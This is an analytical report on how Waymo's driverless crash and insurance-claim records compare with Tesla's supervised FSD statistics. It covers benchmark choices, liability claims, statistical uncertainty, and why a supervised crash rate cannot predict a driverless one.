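Newer research has added little about lane centring. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes HLDI's March 2026 study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. The study found that claims for damage to other people's property were 13% lower with basic emergency braking and 39% lower with the fullest package, which included adaptive cruise control, lane departure prevention and rear emergency braking, but not lane centring. IIHS listed no new crash study of partial automation in its news from May to October 2026.

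### Why the two sets of results disagree

Tesla reports 45% fewer major collisions on highways, while IIHS has found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Tesla measures only miles driven with the system on, whereas IIHS measures all of a car's miles, which helps reconcile the results.

In one trial that Cicchino cites, drivers of Volvos with a similar system used it for 8% to 20% of their highway miles on average. GM drivers who used Super Cruise had it on for 40% of the highway miles where it was available, but nobody ever used it in 28% of the cars that had it. If a system is on for 20% of highway miles and cuts crashes by 45% during those miles, the car's total highway crashes fall by about 9%, assuming the crash risk without the system is the same on all highway miles.

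At 20% use, even a system that prevented every lane-departure crash while it was on would lower the total by only about 20%. Cicchino's study could not have detected a change that small. Her BMW estimate is based on 72 highway crashes in cars with partial automation, and its interval runs from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more. Her results therefore don't rule out a benefit like the one Tesla claims, but they suggest that putting these systems in cars has not brought a large drop in crashes.

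The Nissan and BMW systems also differ from FSD because they are early designs that drivers use mainly on highways. Only 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstates, so even perfect highway automation could prevent only a small share of all crashes. FSD also handles junctions and city streets, where most crashes happen, and Tesla's largest reduction is on arterials. Results from the Nissan and BMW systems provide little evidence of how well FSD works on those roads.

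Even so, the Nissan result is a reason for caution about Tesla's method. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less often, but Cicchino found that this was also true on roads where the system was mostly off. Tesla could run a similar check by publishing how often regular FSD users crash when driving manually on each class of road. If they crash much less than other Tesla owners even with FSD off, some of FSD's apparent benefit comes from the drivers.

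Tesla and IIHS also disagree about whether these systems keep drivers alert. Tesla's cabin cameras detected 67% fewer signs of fatigue per mile on FSD than in manual highway driving. Cicchino cites several studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer. Both findings could be true, since a driver who isn't tired can still look away from the road.

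Cicchino recommends studies that use data from the cars themselves to establish when and where drivers have the system on. In one such study of Super Cruise, LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) compared driving in similar conditions and found hard braking less likely with the system engaged than in manual driving. Hard braking is easier to study than crashes because it is far more common, but Tesla has enough mileage to make the same comparison for collisions.

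## Insurance claims as a separate measure of harm

Police reports, federal filings and telemetry record crashes regardless of who caused them. Liability claims are narrower because they are requests for an insurer to pay for harm its customer did to someone else. Waymo has published its claims rate per driverless mile, but nobody has published an equivalent figure for driver-assist cars.

### What a liability claim records

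Liability insurance has two parts. Property damage liability pays for other people's vehicles and belongings, and bodily injury liability pays for other people's injuries. Neither covers repairs to the at-fault driver's own car.

When a car waiting at a red light is hit from behind, a crash rate counts both vehicles, but normally only the rear driver's insurer pays a liability claim. This difference matters for Waymo because its cars are hit from behind much more often than they hit the car ahead.

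An insurance adjuster decides how much responsibility each side bears. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, counted any claim that ended, or would probably end, in a payment. A driver who was 20% responsible therefore counts the same as one who was entirely responsible. Claims data also give the cost of an injury rather than its medical severity, and a count of claims treats a stiff neck the same as a broken back. One collision can produce both a property claim and an injury claim, so adding the two totals would count some crashes twice.

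Di Lillo and colleagues argue that claims capture more crashes than police reports do and record them by more consistent standards. Claims can also include injuries that the police miss, such as neck pain that starts two days after a crash. But recent claims totals are provisional, because new claims can arrive months after a crash and open ones can close without payment.

Counting claims by fault can also hide bad driving. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, the adjuster may well blame the driver behind. A robotaxi's cameras may also help its operator defeat claims that a human driver would have no evidence to dispute, which would lower the claims rate without preventing any crashes.

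### The first 3.8 million driverless miles

Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo's claims in San Francisco and Phoenix with those of human drivers insured by clients of Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. Three of the six authors worked for Swiss Re and three for Waymo. The claim counts below are calculated from the paper's rates and mileages. Rates are per million miles, with 95% intervals.

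| How the Waymo was driven | Miles (millions) | Injury claims | Injury rate | Human rate | Property claims | Property rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless | 3.9 | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.95) | 1.11 | 3 | 0.78 (0.16 to 2.27) | 3.26 |
| System on, trained supervisor | 35.2 | 3 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.25) | 1.09 | 6 | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.37) | 3.17 |
| Manually, by a trained driver | 14.4 | 8 | 0.55 (0.24 to 1.09) | 1.01 | 32 | 2.22 (1.52 to 3.13) | 3.34 |

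At the human rate, the driverless cars would have had about 4.3 injury claims, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1.4%. That is decent evidence, but one late injury claim would have made the result statistically insignificant by the study's own test. The researchers counted claims only up to 1 August 2023, the last day of driving in the study, so people hurt in the final weeks had little time to claim. Di Lillo and colleagues consider late claims less likely for Waymo because it detects collisions promptly, but prompt detection doesn't affect how long an injured person waits before claiming.

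The manual row shows results for trained drivers in Waymo's own cars, which is an unusual benchmark. These drivers had 34% fewer property claims than the general public, so careful driving in a well-equipped car explains part of the gap between Waymo and average drivers. The driverless claim rate was 65% lower than that of the trained drivers, but it is based on only three claims.

The cars had fewer property claims per mile with a trained supervisor than without one. Nine claims are too few to rule out chance, but supervisors who catch the software's mistakes would produce this pattern. The researchers counted a collision as supervised if the system had been on in the five seconds before impact, the same window Tesla uses. They also counted later collisions, which a fixed window would miss, if a manoeuvre by the system had created the danger.

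### Turning insured years into miles

Swiss Re's benchmark for this study drew on more than 600,000 claims from 2016 to 2021. Insurers know how many cars they cover and for how long, but usually not how far each one travels, so the researchers had to convert years into miles:

claims per mile = claims per insured car per year ÷ average miles per car per year.

A group of 100 cars with four claims a year has a rate of 3.3 claims per million miles if each car travels 12,000 miles a year, and 4.0 if each travels 10,000.

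The researchers estimated average mileage from government traffic counts and vehicle registrations. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* criticises the benchmark because this estimate may be inaccurate. Even if people drove 25% further than estimated, the reduction in property claims would still be 70%, instead of 76%.

Some aspects of the study's method favored human drivers over Waymo. The researchers used statewide mileage averages, which were higher than the urban ones and so produced a lower human claims rate. They also couldn't remove freeway claims and miles from the human data, although crashes are less frequent on freeways and Waymo's cars mostly stayed off them.

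Swiss Re's benchmark matches location less closely than Waymo's crash-based benchmark does. Swiss Re selected cars by the owner's home zip code because its data didn't show where crashes happened. Most claims arise close to home, but a commuter who lives outside San Francisco and crashes downtown wouldn't appear in Swiss Re's benchmark.

### Twenty-five million miles and a benchmark of newer cars

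In a second study, which Waymo (2024) announced that December, researchers at Swiss Re and Waymo extended the comparison to 25.3 million driverless miles. The second study added Los Angeles and Austin and used a benchmark of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, and both injury claims were still open.

The intervals below are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known. The expected counts for newer cars are back-calculated from the published percentages.

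| Claim and benchmark | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage, all cars | 78 | 9 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Property damage, newer cars | About 64 | 9 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Bodily injury, all cars | 26 | 2 | 92% | 72% to 99% |
| Bodily injury, newer cars | About 20 | 2 | 90% | 64% to 99% |

The newer-car benchmark covers model years 2018 to 2021 and answers the objection that Waymo compares modern vehicles with an ageing national fleet. Police data can't settle that objection because, although a crash report can give the age of each car involved, public mileage statistics don't show how many miles cars of each age travel. An insurer knows the model year of every car it covers, including those that never crash.

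The two-point change understates the effect of newer cars. The expected counts imply that human drivers in newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer claims than average, but Waymo's advantage barely changes because it had so few claims itself. The remaining weakness is that newer cars may travel further each year than older ones. If they covered 20% more miles than the benchmark assumed, Waymo's reduction in property claims relative to newer cars would be about 83%.

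Waymo's 92% reduction in injury claims is larger than the 82% reduction in injury crashes on its safety page. This is expected, because the claims measure leaves out most crashes that other drivers cause. But 82% is well within the uncertainty interval for injury claims, so the difference could be due to chance. Two more successful injury claims would have lowered the reduction to 85%.

No larger claims study seems to have followed. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a June 2026 paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars, still relies for its claims evidence on the 25.3 million miles, about 9% of the driverless distance Waymo had covered by the end of that month. An update would most improve the estimate for injuries. If Waymo's claims rate has stayed the same, the interval for the injury reduction, currently 72% to 99%,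 would narrow to about 88% to 95%.

### Loss tables for whole models

The main public claims data for driver-assist cars are tables that HLDI compiles from insurers' records. IIHS's *Insurance losses by make and model* compares hundreds of vehicles with the average under six types of coverage. HLDI adjusts the results for factors such as the driver's age, sex and marital status, the state, and the density of the area. For injury coverages, the tables show only how often people file claims.

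Koopman wrote in November 2025 that these data show Tesla's loss rates to be "nothing special", and called its record on injury and medical claims lacklustre. He gave no figures for individual models. His description fairly challenges the idea that Teslas are exceptionally safe cars to insure, but we can learn little about FSD from it, because the tables combine miles driven with the system on and off, which dilutes any benefit.

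The tables also count claims per insured vehicle year rather than per mile, according to IIHS-HLDI's summary of collision losses. A model whose owners drive 20% further than average could have 17% fewer claims per mile and still have an average number of claims per insured vehicle year. Claim rates also vary greatly with the type of car and the people who buy it. In the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Relative bodily injury liability losses by class and size, 2022–24 model years*, large two-door cars have 74% more injury claims than the average vehicle, and the smallest two-door cars have 38% fewer.

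Results for 2022 to 2024 models include claims only up to early 2025, so they miss most of the driving that Tesla owners have done with FSD. HLDI's studies of particular features better isolate the equipment's effect, but they also count every mile, whether or not the feature was in use.

Tesla's own insurance results don't measure FSD's safety. The direct loss ratio at one of its insurers, Tesla Insurance Co., exceeded 115% in both 2024 and 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Premiums Soared in 2025 With Loss Ratios Worse Than Industry* (2026), meaning that claims cost the company more than $1.15 for every dollar of premium. Frequent crashes could cause that, but so could expensive repairs or premiums that were too low, and the ratio covers manual driving as well as FSD.

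### A discount for automated miles

In January 2026 the digital insurer Lemonade launched a policy that charges Tesla owners about half the usual rate per mile when FSD is on. Reuters reported that Tesla gives Lemonade access to vehicle data that can be used to distinguish FSD miles from manual ones. In October Lemonade extended the policy to Teslas with older computers, at a discount that a summary by the stock-news site Kavout put at 30%. By November it offered the policy in six states.

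Tesla's own insurance offers a much smaller discount. Drivers who use FSD for more than half their miles get up to 10% off, and Electrek notes that the discount applies only to certain coverages.

Lemonade publicly justifies its discount with Tesla's crash statistics, not with insurance claims. It cites a 52% overall reduction in crashes with FSD (14% on highways and 63% elsewhere) without giving the period or the type of crash. The highway figure is far below the 45% in Tesla's European dossier. Lemonade's *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe* supports its title with Tesla's claim of seven times fewer collisions, which would be a reduction of 86%, not the 50% that "twice as safe" implies. Lemonade's *Insuring Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a presentation to state insurance legislators, moves directly from the premise that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers to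 Tesla's "self-driving mode", although the evidence for driverless cars doesn't apply to a system that needs a supervisor.

Lemonade's investor updates through November 2026 include no claims rate or loss ratio for FSD miles. The discount therefore shows that one insurer is willing to risk charging less for those miles, perhaps partly to win customers, but it adds no independent evidence about crashes.

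Even a profitable discount for miles driven with FSD wouldn't prove that the system prevents crashes, because an insurer can predict what a mile will cost without knowing why. If people use FSD mainly in good weather on easy roads, those miles will cost less to insure even if the system contributes nothing to safety.

### What mutual insurers want to see

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a US trade group, is more cautious. In July 2026 it responded to the IIHS recount of Waymo's crashes by asking for "credible claims data", according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). NAMIC wants data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers rate automated miles differently from human ones. Insurers can't set a price from claim frequency alone. If automated cars have half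 as many claims but each costs 60% more, the total cost of claims is only 20% lower.

"Credible" also has a technical meaning for actuaries, who blend a small group's own record with that of a larger population:

estimated rate = Z × group's own rate + (1 − Z) × benchmark rate.

The weight Z, called credibility, runs from 0 to 1. Under one traditional rule, it reaches 1 at 1,082 claims, enough for chance to move the count by less than 5% nine times out of ten. Below that, the number of claims is divided by 1,082, and Z is the square root of the result. Waymo's nine property claims would get a weight of about 0.09, so the blended rate would be only 8% below the human one, despite the 88% reduction in the data. The rule exists to keep premiums stable and is much stricter than a test of whether Waymo has fewer claims, so an insurer can accept that the reduction is real but still have too few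 claims to base premiums on it.

Access to data is another obstacle. NAMIC warned in October 2025 that the law does not clearly establish who owns the data from autonomous vehicles or who may see it.

### Why the claims figures can't be compared yet

Waymo's figures give liability claims per driverless mile for a commercial fleet. According to IIHS's *Auto insurance*, HLDI's tables cover only vehicles insured for personal use. They give each model's claims per insured year relative to an average. The two sets of figures cannot be converted to a common measure, because HLDI's tables do not include the miles driven on FSD or the claims that arose during those miles.

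An ordinary claim file won't show whether FSD was on, because the claim goes to the same policy either way. Someone has to match the claim to the car's data and decide how to classify a crash that happens after the driver takes over.

Lemonade and Tesla's insurance business have both claims and FSD mileage data, and could produce a useful first result without billions of miles. If manual driving led to three property-damage claims per million miles and FSD halved that rate, 10 million FSD miles would produce about 15 claims instead of 30. The 95% interval for a count of 15 is roughly 8 to 25. That would be enough to show a reduction, but not to measure it precisely or to separate the system's effect from that of easier roads.

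## Putting the two kinds of figure side by side

Insurance claims don't yet allow a comparison between Waymo's robotaxis and Teslas on FSD. The two companies' crash rates allow a rough one, but only after several adjustments, because the headline figures have little in common except that both count crashes regardless of fault.

| | Waymo: 82% fewer | Tesla: "nine times fewer" (89%) |
|---|---|---|
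| Event counted | A crash in which someone is reportedly hurt, however slightly | A crash in which an airbag or other one-use restraint fires |
| Whose injury counts | Anyone's, inside or outside the Waymo | Nobody's; the restraint must fire in the Tesla |
| Data source | Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA | Signals the cars send to Tesla |
| Engagement window | None needed, because the system drives throughout | FSD on at impact or in the five seconds before |
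| Roads | Mainly city streets | All roads, with 58% of miles on highways |
| Place | Parts of five US metropolitan areas | The United States and Canada |
| Period | All driverless miles to June 2026 | The latest 12 months |
| Benchmark | Human drivers in the same areas, raised for unreported injuries | Tesla's estimate for the average US vehicle, from tow-away crashes |
| Human role | Remote workers can advise, but nobody supervises | The driver supervises and can take over |

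### The comparison in steps

Waymo's cars are in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or one per 1.5 million miles. Teslas on FSD had 0.19 major collisions per million miles in the February 2026 figures, or one per 5.3 million. Waymo's count includes far less severe crashes than Tesla's, so the roughly 3.5-fold difference between the rates doesn't show that Teslas are safer.

Waymo's airbag figures are closer to what Tesla counts. Waymo's cars had 0.29 crashes per million miles in which an airbag fired in any vehicle, about 1.5 times Tesla's rate. Unlike Tesla's, that figure includes crashes in which only another vehicle's airbags fired. Waymo's published percentages imply that its own cars' airbags fired in about 13 crashes over 271.3 million miles, or 0.048 per million miles, about a quarter of Tesla's rate.

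The next adjustment is for road type, because only about 3 billion of the first 8.2 billion FSD miles were on city streets, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). Tesla's European dossier lists 240 major collisions in 706 million non-highway FSD miles from January to October 2025, or one per 2.9 million miles. Tesla's safety page gave the same rate in November 2025. Waymo's rate is about a seventh of that.

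Tesla's more recent figures allow an estimate for 2026. By late July, FSD was averaging 5.5 million miles per major collision on all roads, or 0.18 per million miles. Motorhead puts the non-highway share of FSD miles at 42% in Tesla's October report. In late 2025, FSD had about 3.07 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. If that ratio still holds and h is the highway rate, then

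0.18 = h × (0.58 + 0.42 × 3.07).

This gives a highway rate of about 0.10 and a non-highway rate of about 0.30, or one major collision per 3.3 million miles.

| What the comparison uses | Waymo, per million miles | FSD, per million miles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury against major collisions | 0.67 | 0.19 | FSD 3.5 times lower |
| Airbag in any vehicle against major collisions | 0.29 | 0.19 | FSD 1.5 times lower |
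| Airbag in the Waymo against major collisions | 0.048 | 0.19 | Waymo 4 times lower |
| The same, with FSD off highways in 2025 | 0.048 | 0.34 | Waymo 7 times lower |
| The same, with FSD off highways in 2026 (estimate) | 0.048 | 0.30 | Waymo 6 times lower |

With only thirteen crashes, the 95% interval is roughly 7 to 22, so the sixfold gap could be anywhere from 3.6-fold to 12-fold. Chance therefore doesn't explain the gap, but differences in what the companies count might explain a good part of it.

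### The differences that remain

The comparison depends most on which vehicles' airbags are counted. Counting only those in a company's own vehicles favors Waymo unusually strongly, because in most of its airbag crashes the airbag fires in the other vehicle. Tesla publishes no figure that includes airbags in other vehicles. Among human drivers in Waymo's areas, crashes in which an airbag fires in any vehicle are about 1.5 times as common as crashes in which one fires in the driver's own vehicle. If the same ratio applied to FSD, its 2025 non-highway rate for any-vehicle airbag crashes would be about 0.52 per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.29. Waymo's rate would still be lower, but by a factor of less than two.

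Tesla's count also includes crashes that triggered restraints other than airbags, such as seat-belt tensioners, which makes FSD look worse than an airbag-only count would. Motorhead's figures imply about 145 federal reports of Tesla driver-assist crashes with an airbag deployment off highways in the first nine months of 2025. Judging by its mileage, Tesla's own count for those months was about 200 major collisions in cars with its newest computer alone. The federal number should be larger but is smaller, as with the totals for all roads, either because many major collisions deploy no airbag or because Tesla's federal reports were incomplete. If the whole difference comes from collisions in which no airbag deployed, FSD's airbag-only rate off highways was at most about 0.24 per million miles, no more than five times Waymo's rate of crashes that deployed an airbag in the Waymo vehicle.

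Location has the opposite effect, because Waymo drives in dense cities, while FSD's non-highway miles include suburbs and small towns across North America. Weighting the human benchmark towards the streets Waymo uses raised the benchmark's airbag rate by 18%, which captures part of this effect. No public figure shows how much riskier Waymo's counties are than the places where people use FSD. Waymo's total may also include some freeway miles. If a tenth of its miles were on freeways and produced no airbag crashes, excluding them would reduce the sixfold gap to about 5.6.

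The five-second window and lost telemetry both lower Tesla's rate. Public data aren't enough to determine by how much, though a modest number of missing crashes wouldn't change the comparison much.

FSD also benefits because drivers can choose when to use it and, above all, because they supervise it. We can't measure either effect with public data, but the effect of supervision could be larger than everything else on the list.

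Even though nobody supervises them, Waymo's cars appear to have fewer crashes that fire their own airbags than Tesla's do. For crashes that fire an airbag in any vehicle, the estimated gap is small enough that uncertainty about Tesla's other restraints could account for nearly all of it. The data don't support a single number for how much safer one fleet is than the other.

### The same benchmark for both

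Tesla advertises a larger percentage reduction than Waymo, 89% against 82%, but that lead depends on the benchmarks. Removing the underreporting adjustment lowers Waymo's figure from 82% to 74%. Insurance claims suggest that people in newer cars crash about a fifth less than average, so comparing Waymo with newer cars would lower the 82% to about 78%.

Tesla's percentage falls further. Marco Benedetti's recount for Reuters included only airbag crashes for the average driver, which cut the claimed advantage to about a third of its size. The same correction would turn "nine times fewer" into about three times fewer, or 67% fewer. Using newer, manually driven Teslas as the benchmark gives 60% fewer with the July 2026 figures. Matching the mix of roads as well gave 49% fewer in the 2025 data.

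Applying one benchmark to both fleets is more informative. The table uses the rate of airbag deployments in Waymo's own vehicles and FSD's measured 2025 rate of major collisions off highways.

| Benchmark | Rate per million miles | Waymo (0.048) | FSD off highways (0.34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's US average for non-highway roads | 1.98 | 98% lower | 83% lower |
| Human drivers in Waymo's areas, own airbag | 1.06 | 95% lower | 68% lower |
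| Manual Teslas with active safety features, off highways | 0.75 | 94% lower | 55% lower |

Changing the benchmark moves FSD's percentage by 28 points and Waymo's by four, because Waymo's rate is small compared with all three benchmarks. Changing the benchmark can't affect which fleet has the lower rate. The 68% figure probably makes FSD look safer than it is, since it compares FSD's driving across a continent with human driving in some dense cities. The 55% figure comes from comparing Teslas with Teslas, but FSD drivers spend more of their non-highway miles on arterials, which are safer. Correcting for that gives 52%.

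Using Tesla's method, Waymo could advertise an even larger gap than Tesla does. It could compare its one crash per 21 million miles with the overall US average that Tesla cites, one per 660,000 miles, and claim 32 times fewer crashes per mile, but that claim would have the same flaw as Tesla's.

### Why a supervised rate can't predict a driverless one

It is tempting to read FSD's record as a forecast of how the cars would do with nobody watching. A simple model shows why it isn't one. Let e be the number of software errors per million miles that would cause a major collision if nobody stepped in, c the share of them that drivers catch, and b the rate of collisions that would happen either way, such as another car running a red light. Then

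supervised rate = e × (1 − c) + b

driverless rate = e + b.

FSD's supervised rate off highways was 0.34 in 2025. Suppose b is 0.04, so uncaught software errors cause the other 0.30. Every row below is consistent with Tesla's published rate.

| Share of dangerous errors drivers catch | Dangerous errors per million miles | Driverless major collisions per million miles | Compared with human drivers in Waymo's areas (1.06) |
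|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.34 | 68% lower |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.64 | 40% lower |
| 90% | 3 | 3.04 | Almost 3 times as high |
| 99% | 30 | 30.04 | 28 times as high |

If drivers prevent more than about 71% of the crashes the software would otherwise have, the same software without them would crash more often than people do. Tesla doesn't publish that share.

Drivers can't work out that share from their own experience. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on city streets would encounter a dangerous error about once every three years in the 99% case, and about once every 33 years in the 90% case. Most owners could truthfully report years of uneventful driving with software that would be far more dangerous than a human driver without supervision.

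Improvement over time is just as hard to interpret, because drivers may pay less attention as the software gets better. Suppose an old version makes 3 dangerous errors per million miles and drivers catch 90% of them, while a new version makes 1 and drivers catch 70%. The supervised rate is 0.3 collisions per million miles for both versions, even though the new one makes a third as many errors. Better attention monitoring could also lower the supervised rate without any change to the software.

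The driver can also cause crashes that a driverless car wouldn't have. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and hit a house. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had FSD engaged, but data from the car indicate that they manually overrode it before the crash. Tesla's rules would count the collision as an FSD crash if a restraint deployed and FSD was on in the last five seconds before impact. Removing the driver would prevent crashes of this kind, but no one would be there to correct the errors that drivers now catch.

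Waymo's insurance record provides one measurement of how supervision affects claims. In the first Swiss Re study, Waymo's cars had about 4.6 times as many property-damage claims per mile without a trained supervisor as with one. There were only nine claims in all, so the true ratio could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 21. Trained supervisors also probably catch more errors than ordinary owners do.

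The best evidence about driverless Teslas will come from their own crash record. Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million miles without a monitor by the end of September 2026. They would need about 3.5 million miles with no airbag deployments to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was below the 1.06 per million miles of human drivers in Waymo's areas. Even that result would apply only to the robotaxis' modified software in their service areas, not to customers' cars across the country.

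### Deaths

Neither company's figures settle whether its cars kill fewer people. Waymo lacks the miles, while Tesla has the miles but doesn't publish the count.

Tesla's claim that FSD could save over 32,000 lives a year implies a human death rate. The claim assumes FSD is seven times safer than human drivers, so the lives saved would be six-sevenths of all deaths, which puts the total at about 37,000 a year. Over 3.3 trillion miles, that is 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

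Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes rather than people killed, so the death rate for human drivers needs converting before the two can be compared. If the average fatal crash kills 1.1 people and involves 1.5 vehicles, human-driven vehicles are in about 1.54 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 4.2 fatal crashes, including those that other drivers caused. The expected number for Waymo's cities could easily be half or twice that, because fatal crash rates differ so much between places.

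Waymo publishes deaths only as part of "serious injury or worse", a category that covers about three of its crashes. If none of those crashes was fatal, that would be mildly encouraging, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 1.5% chance of having no fatal crashes. If all three were fatal, the record would not show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers, because the same fleet would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 40% of the time.

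The mileage Waymo needs depends on how large the true reduction is and how precisely anyone wants to know it:

| Goal | Fatal crashes needed in the data | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a fleet with about 83% fewer is better than human drivers | 1, where human drivers would have 6 | 390 million |
| Show that a fleet with 50% fewer is better than human drivers | 8, where human drivers would have 16 | 1 billion |
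| Measure the rate of a fleet with 80% fewer to within about 20% | 96 | 31 billion |

Waymo could reach the first of these totals fairly soon, but a precise estimate is far beyond its present scale.

FSD passed 10 billion miles in 2026, according to Electrek. At the human rate, cars covering that distance would be in about 154 fatal crashes. If FSD halved the rate, there would be 77, with an interval of roughly 61 to 96, so chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. But Tesla's safety figures don't include deaths. The company's explanation, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*, is that it doesn't manually verify what happened to people in each crash and considers airbag deployments a reliable proxy for severity.

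Federal reports supply some of the missing data. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver-assist crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. FSD mileage was also growing quickly, so a record count doesn't by itself show that safety got worse. At late April's pace, owners would have driven about 900 million miles with FSD that month. Human-driven vehicles would be in about 14 fatal crashes over that distance.

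The large apparent reduction from 14 to four doesn't give a usable death rate for FSD, because the mileage is worldwide and the reports cover only the United States. Late reports, lost telemetry, newer cars, highway driving and human supervision also make FSD look safer in this comparison. The FSD figure includes Autopilot's crashes but not its miles, which makes FSD look less safe.

Tesla's redactions also mean that outsiders often can't tell whether Autopilot or FSD was on during a crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies further deaths in the federal filings, but as its title suggests, it is unclear which system was on.

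### Where public comparisons go wrong

News reports and experts often set the companies' numbers side by side without these adjustments. Villpress covered Tesla's November 2025 report alongside Waymo's claim to be five times safer than human drivers. The article first gives one major collision per 5 million miles for FSD, then one per 2.9 million, under a heading about separating FSD from Autopilot. The second figure is for FSD off highways, but a reader would reasonably conclude that the two numbers contradict each other or that one describes Autopilot. The article also attributes the corresponding benchmark of 505,000 miles to federal data, although it is Tesla's own estimate.

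Koopman is much more careful, but his comparison has a subtler mismatch. He sets Tesla's claim of 5.9 times fewer major collisions beside Waymo's 79% reduction in airbag crashes, which he converts to 4.8 times. Tesla's figure is for highways, counts only crashes in which restraints deploy in the Tesla, and uses the tow-away benchmark. Waymo's is for city streets, counts crashes in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle, and uses local drivers' airbag crashes as the benchmark. Koopman mentions Waymo's better benchmark and Tesla's human supervisor, and he concludes only that Tesla doesn't stand out from its rivals. But the pairing makes Tesla look slightly ahead. Waymo's latest figure for crashes that deploy airbags in its own vehicles, the closest match to Tesla's measure, is 22 times fewer than for human drivers.

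Fortune (2026) made the opposite error, unfairly to Tesla's robotaxis, by comparing all their reported crashes, however slight, with a rate of one "minor collision" per 229,000 miles. A minor collision, as Tesla defines it, must change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, which excludes most car-park scrapes. Fortune also described the 229,000-mile figure as the rate for people driving Teslas, but it is Tesla's estimate for the average US vehicle.
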